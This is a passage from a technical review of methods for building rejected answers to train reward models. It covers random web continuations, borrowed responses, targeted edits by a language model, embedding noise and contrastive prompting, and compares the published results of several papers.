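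Fan and colleagues attribute the failure of the sentence rule, the tidier method, to its effect on the rest of the batch. The rule discards many passages, so the ones left in a batch tend to come from unrelated pages, and the reward model can reject them easily. The standard recipe often keeps neighbouring passages from one document in the same batch, like the two on geometry in the example above, and these are harder to tell apart.

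If this explanation is right, the most useful negatives in the method are these neighbours, and truly unrelated text contributes much less.

The experiment doesn't prove it, because the two versions differ in the text they keep as well as in their neighbours. A cut in mid-sentence also gives the reward model a grammatical clue, since the true continuation has to complete the broken sentence. A reward model could learn a lot from that clue, and some of what it learns might help it judge whether an answer is coherent. A cleaner test would keep the cuts the same and fill some batches with neighbours and others with passages from unrelated pages.

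Neighbours can also be false negatives. One page in FineMath gives a problem about the height of a room, then lists ten similar problems about boxes and diagonals. On a longer page like this, a later list of problems could follow the opening almost as well as the true continuation does, but the loss would still train the model to score it lower.

### Selecting answers and training a policy

Fan and colleagues tested the scores in best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers per question, written by Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH500), detecting hateful statements (ToxiGen) and following exact instructions (IFEval). The 7B reward model gave larger and steadier improvements than the 3B one, and both helped the larger Llama models more. The Skywork models were better in most settings, although the 7B reward model matched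 or beat at least one of them on MATH500 and ToxiGen.

The centring penalty mattered more here than on RewardBench 2. Compared with an untrained reward model, the Llama 3B reward model raised the 8B policy's best accuracy on GSM8K by just over 5 points with the penalty and by 2.8 points without it. The model trained without the penalty did well at small N but got worse as N grew, and eventually did worse than picking an answer at random. On RewardBench 2, the overall gains were closer, at 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it, and the model trained without it had slightly higher peaks in mathematics and safety.

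Adding a constant to every score does not change which answer best-of-N selects, so the penalty must help in some other way. Fan and colleagues suggest that it prevents a few poor answers from getting extremely high scores. That would fit the decline at large N, since a larger sample is more likely to include such an answer.

Their summary measure can make a weak reward model look better than it is, because it takes the best accuracy at any N, including N = 1, where there is only one answer to choose from. A reward model that lowered accuracy at every larger N would still be credited with the accuracy of a single answer.

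The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only comparisons between answers to the same question matter. The control used the same Qwen 7B model with a random, untrained scoring layer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the policy solved.

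| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained control | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web continuations | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

On MATH, the 3B policy improved by 15.2 points with the trained reward model and by 13.1 with the control, so most of the gain did not come from learning from web text. The control's random scoring layer computes a fixed combination of features from a capable language model, so it consistently scores some kinds of answer higher than others, unlike a random reward. These may have been answers that finished within the 512-token limit or gave the result in the expected form, though this is a guess. Every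 row except the first reports the best of five passes through the training data, which slightly raises the scores of all the trained policies.

The trained reward model beat the control in all four columns, by 0.7 to 2.1 points, which is evidence of a real but small signal. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 0.7-point gap for the 8B policy amounts to about nine questions. The untrained control also came within two points of the larger Skywork model on MATH with the 3B policy, which makes the trained model's comparison with Skywork less impressive.

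### Random responses added to judged pairs

A developer who already has judged pairs can add random negatives to them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* with 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Their model reads two responses together and gives the probability that one beats the other, instead of scoring each response separately.

Their argument starts from two possible causes of a preference. One is how well each response meets the prompt. The other is what they call an artifact, a shortcut that does not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If better responses also tend to be longer, judged pairs alone cannot always show which cause is at work. Moving a response to another prompt separates the two, since the response keeps its length and formatting but no longer answers the question.

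For each prompt, Liu and colleagues add the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples to the prompt's own pair. This gives six responses, four of which were written for other prompts.

| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two responses that belong | 1 | Original preference |
| One that belongs, one borrowed | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

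Even the response that annotators rejected should rank above one borrowed from another prompt, assuming it at least attempts the question. When both responses are borrowed, they tie, and the target probability is 50%. For a question about boiling water, this target applies to a paragraph on bread paired with a longer, neatly formatted response on income tax.

Every response in the dataset is the chosen one in four new pairs, under its own prompt, and the rejected one in four more, under other prompts. The chosen and rejected responses in the new pairs therefore have the same distribution of lengths and formatting. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs. Adding eight balanced pairs for each original pair would lower that share to about 51%.

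Many of the new examples were too easy to be worth training on. Liu and colleagues first trained a model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new examples, and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. By the numbers they report, they kept about a third of the examples they checked. Many of these were probably ties, since the first model had not been trained on any.

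Their claim that training on these examples removes the causal effect of artifacts on the preference is too strong. Every added example contains at least one response that does not fit the prompt, so a model could learn to ignore length in those cases and still prefer the longer answer when both responses fit. The new data would not penalise this. The experiments suggest that real models generalise better than that, though not perfectly.

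The 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the first RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model gained only 1.2 points on average. The new model trained on 2.4 million examples instead of 700,000, and Liu and colleagues did not test an equally large set without the borrowed responses, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

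The effect on selected answers was much larger. Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 and a statistical adjustment offsets the judge's preference for length. With best-of-64 selection, the adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. They also trained policies directly on pairs labelled by each reward model. The adjusted win rate of these policies rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate rose by only 2.2 points. ODIN, a rival method that corrects only for length, reached an adjusted rate of 48.3%. Most of the improvement in the adjusted rate could therefore come from correcting for length.

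Leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted win rate by less than one point and slightly raised the score on MT-Bench, another test of conversation.

Unlike ODIN, the method can also deal with artifacts that nobody has identified in advance. To test this, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. They then put it in front of some candidate answers in best-of-N selection. The model trained with borrowed responses picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model. Similar tests with an added emoji gave the same result.

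Some qualities, such as safety, matter whatever the prompt is, and the method can weaken the reward model's preference for them. If one borrowed response is safe and the other is dangerous, the tie label trains the model to score them equally. A dangerous response that annotators had rejected can also be labeled the winner because it is on topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering such pairs with a safety model. The problem follows directly from the labels, although accuracy on safety didn't fall in either of their experiments.

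### Mismatched passages and answers

Random pairing can also teach a reward model to check an answer against a document. *Prompt Generate Train (PGT)* (Krishna, 2023) proposes this for systems that answer questions from a company's own files. The reward model takes a passage, a question and an answer, and should give a high score only when the passage supports the answer.

A language model writes a question and answer from a passage. A search system then finds other passages for the same question, leaving out the text the answer was based on. The language model writes a second response explaining why those passages cannot answer the question. Pairing each set of passages with each response gives four cases.

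| | Original answer | Explanation that the question cannot be answered |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | High score | Low score |
| Mismatched passage | Low score | High score |

(Two of the orderings that Krishna prints contradict each other, and the table follows the evident intention.)

Each response appears once with a high score and once with a low one, so the reward model cannot infer the right label from the response's length or style and has to compare the response with the passage. Because the search system looks for relevant text, the mismatched passages will often be about the right subject but lack the answer. Such pairs would teach the model to judge whether the passage supports the response, more than whether the two share a topic. Krishna describes the method but does not test it, so it is unclear from this work how well a reward model would learn the distinction.

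### Whether random pairs teach more than topic

In theory, random negatives teach a reward model to recognize whether a response is associated with its prompt, but a wrong answer can be as closely associated with the prompt as a right one. In experiments with images, Li and colleagues found that a reward model whose only negatives were captions from other images did worse than an untrained one.

The 16.1-point gain in mathematics is the best evidence that a reward model trained on random continuations measures more than topic. All four solutions to each RewardBench 2 problem are on topic, so a score that measured only topic would do no better than chance. Something in the web text, or in how training drew on the language model's existing knowledge, helped the reward model distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

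But the sentence-boundary experiment partly supports the objection. When the negatives came mostly from unrelated pages, the gain in mathematics was only 4.6 points and the overall gain nearly vanished. If neighbouring passages cause the difference, the objection is largely correct for unrelated text but much weaker for text from the same document.

Learning whether an answer fits its prompt is also useful in itself. Liu and colleagues saw their largest gain on the hard chat section of RewardBench, which includes fluent answers to a slightly different prompt. Their training data still included the original judged pairs, so the random pairs didn't need to teach the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

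Models trained on judged pairs already learn some of what they would learn from random continuations. When Fan and colleagues ran the 8B Skywork model on a sample of their web text, it scored true continuations about 4 points higher on average than mismatched ones, a margin similar to that of their own centred model. For a developer with plenty of good preference data, random continuations may therefore add less than the gains over an untrained model suggest.

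The evidence is also limited because all of Fan and colleagues' training runs used mathematical pages. They chose mathematics because it made the results easier to interpret, and they expect the method to work on any kind of text, but a page of opinions or product reviews offers far fewer clues to correctness.

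## The case for small edits to a good answer

A paragraph from another web page differs from the right answer in almost every way, so a reward model can't learn from that pair which difference makes an answer worse. When the rejected answer is a copy of an answer about boiling water with one word changed, the model can't rank the pair by author, length or layout, and has to use that word.

Editing also means the label is known in advance, because someone who makes one sentence of a correct answer false knows that the edited version is worse. A judge who compares two freely written answers may have to weigh a clear explanation against a more complete one.

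Edits that damage a good answer range from scrambling its words to changing one named quality. The crudest methods are also the oldest and take the least effort.

### Scrambled and repetitive summaries

Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, used crudely damaged text to train a reward model for summaries. The two datasets, samsum (short conversations) and xsum (news articles), had a reference summary for each text but no comparisons between summaries. Solway treated the references as good and generated five classes of bad output.

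| Bad output | What it shares with the reference summary |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | Nothing |
| The reference summary of another text | Fluency, but not the subject |
| The reference with its words shuffled | Every word, but not the order |
| A correct opening that turns into repetition | The opening |
| A copy of the input text | Whatever the input and the summary have in common |

Only the shuffled and repetitive summaries are edits of a good answer. The summaries of other texts are random negatives. Solway included repetition and copying because models often make these mistakes after ordinary fine-tuning on reference texts.

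The reward model predicted a number for every token, with a target of 1 in a reference summary and 0 in a bad output. Training minimised the squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Each bad output had one-fifth of the weight of a reference, to balance the five classes. Under this loss, the best prediction for a piece of text is its weighted share of appearances in references. A correct opening appears once at full weight in the reference and once at one-fifth weight in the repetitive version, so its best value is 1/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83. Shuffled words almost never appear in a reference, so their best value is close to 0.

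Solway then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy with reinforcement learning on these rewards, subtracting 2.5 for every token beyond the length of the reference, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference summaries. In the table, BLEURT is a trained model's estimate of how people would rate a summary, and overlap is the share of words in common with the reference, adjusted for length.

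| | Extra words, conversations | BLEURT | Overlap | Extra words, news | BLEURT | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 42.0 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.43 | −1.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, cut at the first line break | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −1.8 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Reinforcement learning improved the news summaries a great deal, but so did deleting everything after the first line break in the ordinary model's output. With the reward model, the policy had mostly learned to avoid repetition and to stop in time. The length penalty may have contributed as much to this as the bad examples did, since Solway did not report results for either one alone. Solway suggests adding subtler classes of bad examples, such as hallucinations and valid but poor summaries. Those would probably need a reward for the whole summary,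 because a reader can't recognise such errors until at least part of the text is complete.

Some reward models are still trained with crudely damaged text as the rejected answer. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry training on equal shares of truncated, shuffled and mismatched texts, drawn from children's stories, news and Wikipedia. Truncation always makes the rejected text shorter, so the reward model can learn to prefer length. Shuffling can cause the same problem if it also shortens the text. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of image captions, they also dropped some, which left the rejected captions at 69% of the original length.

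### Damaging one quality at a time

A language model can make subtler changes than these. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a method called Crome that changes one quality of an answer and tries to leave the rest alone. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 judged pairs, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for every step of the editing:

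1. Gemini reads the question and both answers, and names five qualities that matter for this question, such as accuracy or completeness.
2. For each quality, it lists features of an answer that would raise or lower it.
3. It rewrites the chosen answer five times, making one quality worse each time, and rewrites the rejected answer five times, making one quality better each time.
4. It checks each rewrite for a clear change in the intended quality and no change in the others.

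Each rewrite is paired with its original. A damaged version of the chosen answer becomes the rejected response in its pair, and an improved version of the rejected answer becomes the chosen response.

One example is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini damaged accuracy by replacing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they make the sky brighter. It damaged format by removing the table and running the text together. It damaged conciseness by padding the answer, which made the rejected response the longer one in that pair. It damaged clarity by deleting the explanation of how the gases warm the planet. That edit also made the answer less complete, but it still passed the check.

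The chosen answer in the example says that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but cleared land usually reflects more. The accuracy edit replaced this with a claim that cleared land warms because it becomes smoother, which is closer to the truth, since a smooth surface passes less heat to the air. The rewritten answer is still worse overall.

Srivastava and colleagues also add ties. They take two answers to the same question, attach them to an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. The loss for a tie with score gap Δ is

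−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. Liu and colleagues used ties between borrowed responses in the same way, but here many of the tied answers are an original and its rewrite. If Gemini tends to make an answer longer when it improves it, the tie discourages the reward model from valuing the extra length for its own sake.

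Finally, they apply the same filter as Liu and colleagues, dropping new examples that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence. The resulting training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a proof for an idealised case, in which each quality or shortcut is either present or absent, and each edit flips one quality and leaves every shortcut unchanged. A reward model that fits such pairs with as little total weight as possible then comes close to the true reward, even when there are many shortcuts. The part of the error that depends on the number of shortcuts is proportional to √(log(k + ℓ)/m), for k qualities, ℓ shortcuts and m edited pairs. With five qualities, going from 100 shortcuts to 10,000 raises this part by only about 40%, which would explain why developers need not list the shortcuts in advance. But real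 edits do alter shortcuts, as the researchers acknowledge when they explain why they need the ties.

### Crome's accuracy and robustness

The next table gives the accuracy of reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The first five columns are for the original RewardBench. The last is for reWordBench, which alters the same questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos or irrelevant code. Its makers had not released the data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it.

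| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| With borrowed responses, as in Liu and colleagues | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
| With Crome's edits and ties | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

Crome scored about 11 points higher than borrowed responses on safety and about 3 points lower on hard chat. This pattern makes sense, because borrowed responses had already helped Liu and colleagues most on hard chat, and dangerous answers, unlike borrowed responses, are usually on topic. A version of the reward model that takes both answers as input together gained more from Crome. It reached 87.8% on RewardBench, against 82.5% with borrowed responses, and did better on 21 of the 23 types of alteration in reWordBench.

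Crome was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, at 74.0% against 74.6%. The edits helped only on questions and answers from other sources, as expected if they reduce the reward model's reliance on shortcuts specific to the training data.

For best-of-N selection, Srivastava and colleagues used the version that takes both answers as input, with Gemma-2-9B generating the candidates. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred the answer Crome selected in 45% of cases and the one the ordinary reward model selected in 22%, and the rest were ties. With 4 candidates, the figures were 28% and 14%.

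The safety results are less encouraging. Choosing from more candidates led to more harmful answers, and Crome slowed that rise but did not prevent it. With 2 candidates, the selected answer complied with harmful requests in 32.2% of cases with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary reward model. With 32 candidates, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%.

In the ablations, edited pairs alone did worse on both benchmarks than edited pairs combined with any kind of tie. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties used rejected answers that a model had rewritten to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. None of the variants separates damaged answers from improved ones, so the experiments support the whole mixture but don't show how much the edited negatives contributed.

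The choice of editor also matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model with public weights, Crome's lead over borrowed responses fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That is reasonable, but the stronger editor accounts for about half of the original lead.

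These edits also take a lot of compute. Naming the qualities, listing their features, making ten rewrites and checking them takes about 26 language model calls for each original pair, or about 1.6 million for the whole dataset. Editing takes little compute only when it follows simple rules, such as word swaps.

### Small changes to embeddings

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) proposed LENS, a method that alters a response's embedding, the vector of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. A small network then learns to score embeddings, so no new text is needed.

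LENS uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two small networks. The encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 16 numbers, with a range of plausible values for each, and the decoder turns a code back into an embedding. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the codes of chosen and rejected responses apart. Tao and colleagues then add random noise to the codes of both responses in a judged pair, keep the most plausible results, and decode them into new embeddings. Each new pair keeps the label of the original pair.

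Adding noise, as LENS does, is similar to editing but does not produce new labels. A text edit is meant to make a good answer worse, so the edited version can be labeled as the rejected one. The noise in LENS is not meant to make answers worse, so the method must start from pairs that have already been judged, and it will copy any wrong labels among them.

It also depends on the noise being too small to reverse the order of a pair. Tao and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the gap between the new chosen and rejected responses is at least

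original gap − a·σ√d − b·ε,

where the ideal reward function measures the gap, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of values in the code, ε is the reconstruction error, and a and b are constants. With d = 16 and a noise variance of 0.01, σ√d is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. With a variance of 1, it is 4. The guarantee is therefore useful for pairs with a clear winner, but says little about close ones, where a small loss could reverse the order.

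Tao and colleagues tested LENS with 1,000 judged pairs each from HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). For comparison, they had Llama-3.1-8B write more answers and a strong reward model label them. Each resulting reward model selected the best of 16 answers, and a separate Skywork reward model rated the selections.

| Method, with eight times the data | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
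|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 pairs only, small scoring network | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| New text, small scoring network | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| New text, whole model trained | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS beat new text even when the competing reward model trained all its parameters, and making its data took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 for new text. Adding noise directly to the embeddings had almost no effect, so the autoencoder must contribute something beyond random variation. Pushing the two groups of codes apart may build information about the preferences into the decoder. A moderate push helped, but a strong one hurt, perhaps because the new pairs became too easy.

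The amount of noise also mattered. With four times the data, the rating was 1.96 at a noise variance of 0.01, but 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1.0. All these ratings come from one Skywork model, but comparisons judged by GPT-4 give some independent support. In 61% of them, GPT-4 preferred a policy trained on answers selected by LENS to one trained on answers selected by the text-based method.

### Edits that change more than intended

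The argument for editing depends on keeping everything else the same, and language models are bad at this. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when instructed to change only one feature. The paper was measuring what reward models respond to, but the same problem would affect training data. If a developer had GPT-4o insert a factual error into answers full of typing errors, the chosen answers would contain the typing errors and the rejected ones would not, so a reward model could learn to prefer answers with typing errors.

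Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. In one experiment, they measured how a reward model responds to film reviews that start with a vowel, though the first letter should make no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "It wsa great to see…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
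| First rewrite, "Great to see…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite, "It was great to see…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero, because GPT-4o removed the typing errors from both. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite got worse as typing errors increased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

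The same correction could work for training pairs. A model would damage an answer and then repair it, and the repaired version would replace the original as the chosen response, so that the model had rewritten both responses in the pair. Reber and colleagues do not try this. In a related method, Srivastava and colleagues label the repaired version and the original as a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore whatever the rewriting changed.

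Rewriting twice works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature under study. Correcting spelling probably meets the first condition. Making an answer less complete does not, because deleting an explanation shortens the answer and restoring it lengthens the answer, so the difference in length would remain after both rewrites.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that the estimated effect of length was much smaller when they used two rewrites than when they simply compared long and short answers. They suggest that much of the models' apparent bias towards longer answers comes from other differences between the long and short ones.

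### Learning to spot the edit

A reward model that learned to detect traces of editing would be little use for judging a policy's own mistakes, which have no such traces. A developer can check for this by editing a true answer in a way that keeps it true and seeing whether the score falls.

In Crome, Gemini improves as many answers as it damages, so before filtering, rewritten text is the chosen response in half the edited pairs and the rejected response in the other half. A reward model therefore gains nothing from recognising Gemini's style alone, but it could still gain from recognising damage. Real mistakes about the climate are seldom as absurd as the claim that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter, and a reward model could learn to reject absurd claims without learning any climate science.

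Two of Crome's filters have opposing effects. Gemini's check requires noticeable damage and rejects subtle changes, which favours blatant errors. The ordinary reward model then removes pairs it already orders with at least 80% confidence, which should discard many of those with blatant errors.

Rules give the developer more control over what changes. A rule can still produce nonsense, but it will not also correct the spelling, as a language model might. *DynaCF* (2026) uses rules written for each domain instead of free edits by a language model, and uses the edited versions to adjust the weights of training pairs. Pairs for which the rules produce no valid edit keep their original weight, so gaps in the rules do not reduce the dataset.

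### How many kinds of error an edit can cover

Researchers raised a broader objection to small edits before anyone used them to train reward models. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Others had improved such classifiers by also training them on copies of reviews with a few words changed to reverse the sentiment. Howard and colleagues argued that these edits were too simple and often unnatural, so they had a language model with a positive or negative slant write looser versions that kept the main concepts of the originals.

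The best training examples changed the original review more than a word swap would, but less than a complete rewrite. With equal numbers of added reviews, the looser versions raised accuracy on Amazon product reviews to 91.9%, compared with 91.0% and 90.0% for two automatic methods of word replacement. Among the looser versions, however, those closer to the original generally gave better results on new kinds of text, and removing the requirement to keep the concepts made almost every result worse.

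Howard and colleagues also found that edits meant to change a text's sentiment often don't, which leaves the label wrong. In one positive review, an automatic edit replaced "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" with "Fortunately", and the review stayed positive. When they checked a sample of 50 of their own rewrites, only about half of those from one version of the method had changed sentiment, and the word replacements did worse.

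Small edits that people made carefully did much better. They matched the looser rewrites on Amazon reviews and beat them on Twitter posts, 80.3% to 78.7%. Much of the weakness that Howard and colleagues found may therefore come from careless automatic editing, and a 2025 language model edits far better than the tools of 2022. Sentiment is also an easier target than answer quality, since it has only two values.

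Developers can widen the range of errors by varying what they edit and how much. Crome targets different qualities for each question, and Li and colleagues change anywhere from one to all of the editable words and phrases in a caption, which has nearly 14 on average. But the edited answer keeps the plan of the original, however many words change. Swapping words in the explanation of air pressure will not turn it into the story about oxygen. Many of a policy's own mistakes are more like that story, and producing them requires writing a new answer from scratch.

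## The case for having a model write the worse answer

A language model can write the oxygen story in seconds if someone asks for a wrong answer that sounds right. It can also write answers with faults that no rule can produce, such as a dull plot or a condescending or evasive tone, which don't depend on any particular word that a rule could swap. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) needed bad outlines for short stories, so they prompted a model for "a very generic outline" or for one on a slightly different topic.

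A developer who asks a model to write a worse answer knows the label in advance, as with an edit. This helps most when a judge would struggle to tell which of two finished answers is better. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user wants help spreading a damaging claim about someone. When a model sampled two answers in the ordinary way, both went along with the plan. The same model, acting as judge, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its scores for most pairs. When given opposite instructions for the two answers, the model wrote one that warned against the plan and one that encouraged it.

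There are several ways to make a model do worse, and the reliability of the label depends on which one the developer uses.

### Opposite instructions to the same model

In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), Yang and colleagues generate both responses with LLaMA models of 7 or 30 billion parameters that haven't been trained as assistants and simply continue a text. The prompt is a conversation that stops where the assistant's next reply should begin. They write "(giving a helpful response)" beside the assistant's name to get the chosen response, and "(giving an unhelpful response)" to get the rejected one. For harmlessness, they pick at random from 16 pairs of descriptions, such as "(thoughtful response)" and "(thoughtless response)". They also attach the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies, which sharpens the contrast with the new one.

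The two prompts differ by only a word or two, because any other difference in wording could affect the answers in ways unrelated to quality. Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the prompts alike often matters more than making the contrast strong.

The label is right only if the instruction changes the answer. To check this, they trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and counted how often it agreed with the labels. They then tested the reward models trained on the synthetic pairs against 2,000 human judgments. They compared their method with AI labelling (RLAIF), in which the model samples two answers to the plain prompt and judges them itself. All figures are percentages.

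| Training pairs | Labels confirmed, harmlessness | Labels confirmed, helpfulness | Reward accuracy, harmlessness | Reward accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labelling, 7B | 44 | 56 | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| RLCD, 7B | 54 | 68 | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| AI labelling, 30B | 46 | 66 | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| RLCD, 30B | 60 | 74 | 55.9 | 66.7 |

RLCD won every comparison, but its harmlessness accuracy of 52.4% is barely better than guessing. The judge did worse than chance, which also explains much of the large gaps on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the harmful one because the word "harmful" is in the question. When they gave the 30B judge worked examples, the reward model trained on its labels reached 57.0%, slightly better than RLCD.

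Yang and colleagues use an idealised model to explain why the labels could be more accurate. The quality of answers to a given prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores each answer as its quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Such a judge orders 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of hard pairs, where the qualities differ by at most 0.2. If the good and bad instructions shift average quality 3 units apart, the answer written under the good instruction is better in about 98% of all pairs and 57.4% of hard ones. The 57.4% follows from the odds that the better of two answers came from the good instruction, which are e^(3d) to 1 when their qualities differ by d, or 1.35 to 1 at d = 0.1.

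The drawback is that hard pairs become rare, making up about 1% of the data instead of 11%. However, the LLaMA models' shifts were far below 3. The separate reward model confirmed 54% to 74% of the labels, which in this idealised model would correspond to shifts of only 0.1 to 0.9. The true shifts may have been larger, since that reward model makes mistakes too.

Yang and colleagues also took the answers written under opposite instructions, had the model judge them afresh, and trained one policy on the original labels and another on the new ones. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30B model, GPT-4 preferred the two policies about equally on harmlessness and helpfulness, and preferred the one trained on the new labels in 64% of comparisons of story outlines. The smaller model was evidently better at writing a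 bad answer than at recognising one, but this advantage had mostly disappeared in the 30B model. Current judges are far stronger than either LLaMA model, so this argument for model-written negatives has weakened since 2023.

### A ranking assumed before anyone reads the answers

A developer can also get worse answers without asking for them, by using a weaker model. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assume that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt gives the better answer. Their method, ALMoST, ranks five set-ups in advance:

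1. LLaMA-30B with three improved example conversations
2. LLaMA-30B with five ordinary ones
3. LLaMA-13B with three ordinary ones
4. LLaMA-7B with three ordinary ones
5. LLaMA-7B with one ordinary one

The examples serve as the instruction, because the model tends to answer a new question placed after them in the same manner. In one ordinary conversation, a user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, and the assistant asks whether the user means salt in the water. In the improved version, the assistant says yes and gives a numbered list of reasons.

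Kim and colleagues concede that their assumptions "are often wrong". They assumed the 13B model would give better answers than the 7B model, but when they asked for facts about the moon, the 13B model replied "What would you like to know?" and the 7B model gave a short, relevant description. When they asked for the main language of South America, a lower-ranked set-up answered only "Spanish", while the top-ranked one gave a figure of about 537 million Spanish speakers there, which is more than the continent's population.

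They tested the assumption by having GPT-4 compare each set-up with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, in 160 verdicts. The five set-ups won 77, 39, 17, 12 and 12 times, in the order listed above, so the bottom three are close to a tie. Example quality mattered more than model size. LLaMA-7B with the improved examples won 52 times, more than LLaMA-30B with the ordinary ones.

Two filters are meant to remove the mistakes. The first discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also requires the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, or not unusually short for that question. For example, if the five answers to a question average 400 characters with a standard deviation of 200, a chosen answer that is shorter than the rejected one must exceed 300 characters. The second filter is a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer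 websites. It keeps a pair only if it ranks the two answers in the assumed order. About 13,700 pairs remained. The table gives accuracy on human judgments of helpfulness.

| Training data or rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.4 |
| Assumed ranking, both filters | 65.2 |
| Without the StackExchange filter | 63.3 |
| Without the phrase and length filter | 55.5 |
| StackExchange pairs only | 63.7 |
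| 11,738 human-judged pairs | 65.2 |
| 43,835 human-judged pairs | 71.8 |

The synthetic pairs did as well as a similar number of human-judged ones, a good result for data that no annotator had ranked. But without the first filter, the reward model did worse than a rule that just picks the longer answer, so the assumed ranking is not enough. With filtering, the reward model beats the length rule by almost six points. Kim and colleagues argue from this that their filter avoids length bias, but a reward model that relied mostly on length and a little on content could also beat the rule by that much.

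### A second answer written from the first

RMBoost, a method by Shen and colleagues, includes the first answer and the intended preference label in the prompt for the second. For a worse second answer, the prompt contains the question, the good answer and a definition of each relevant quality, followed by instructions to select a few of those qualities and then write an answer that is worse in those respects. For the boiling-water question, the model might select truthfulness and completeness, then give lack of oxygen as the cause and leave out vapour pressure.

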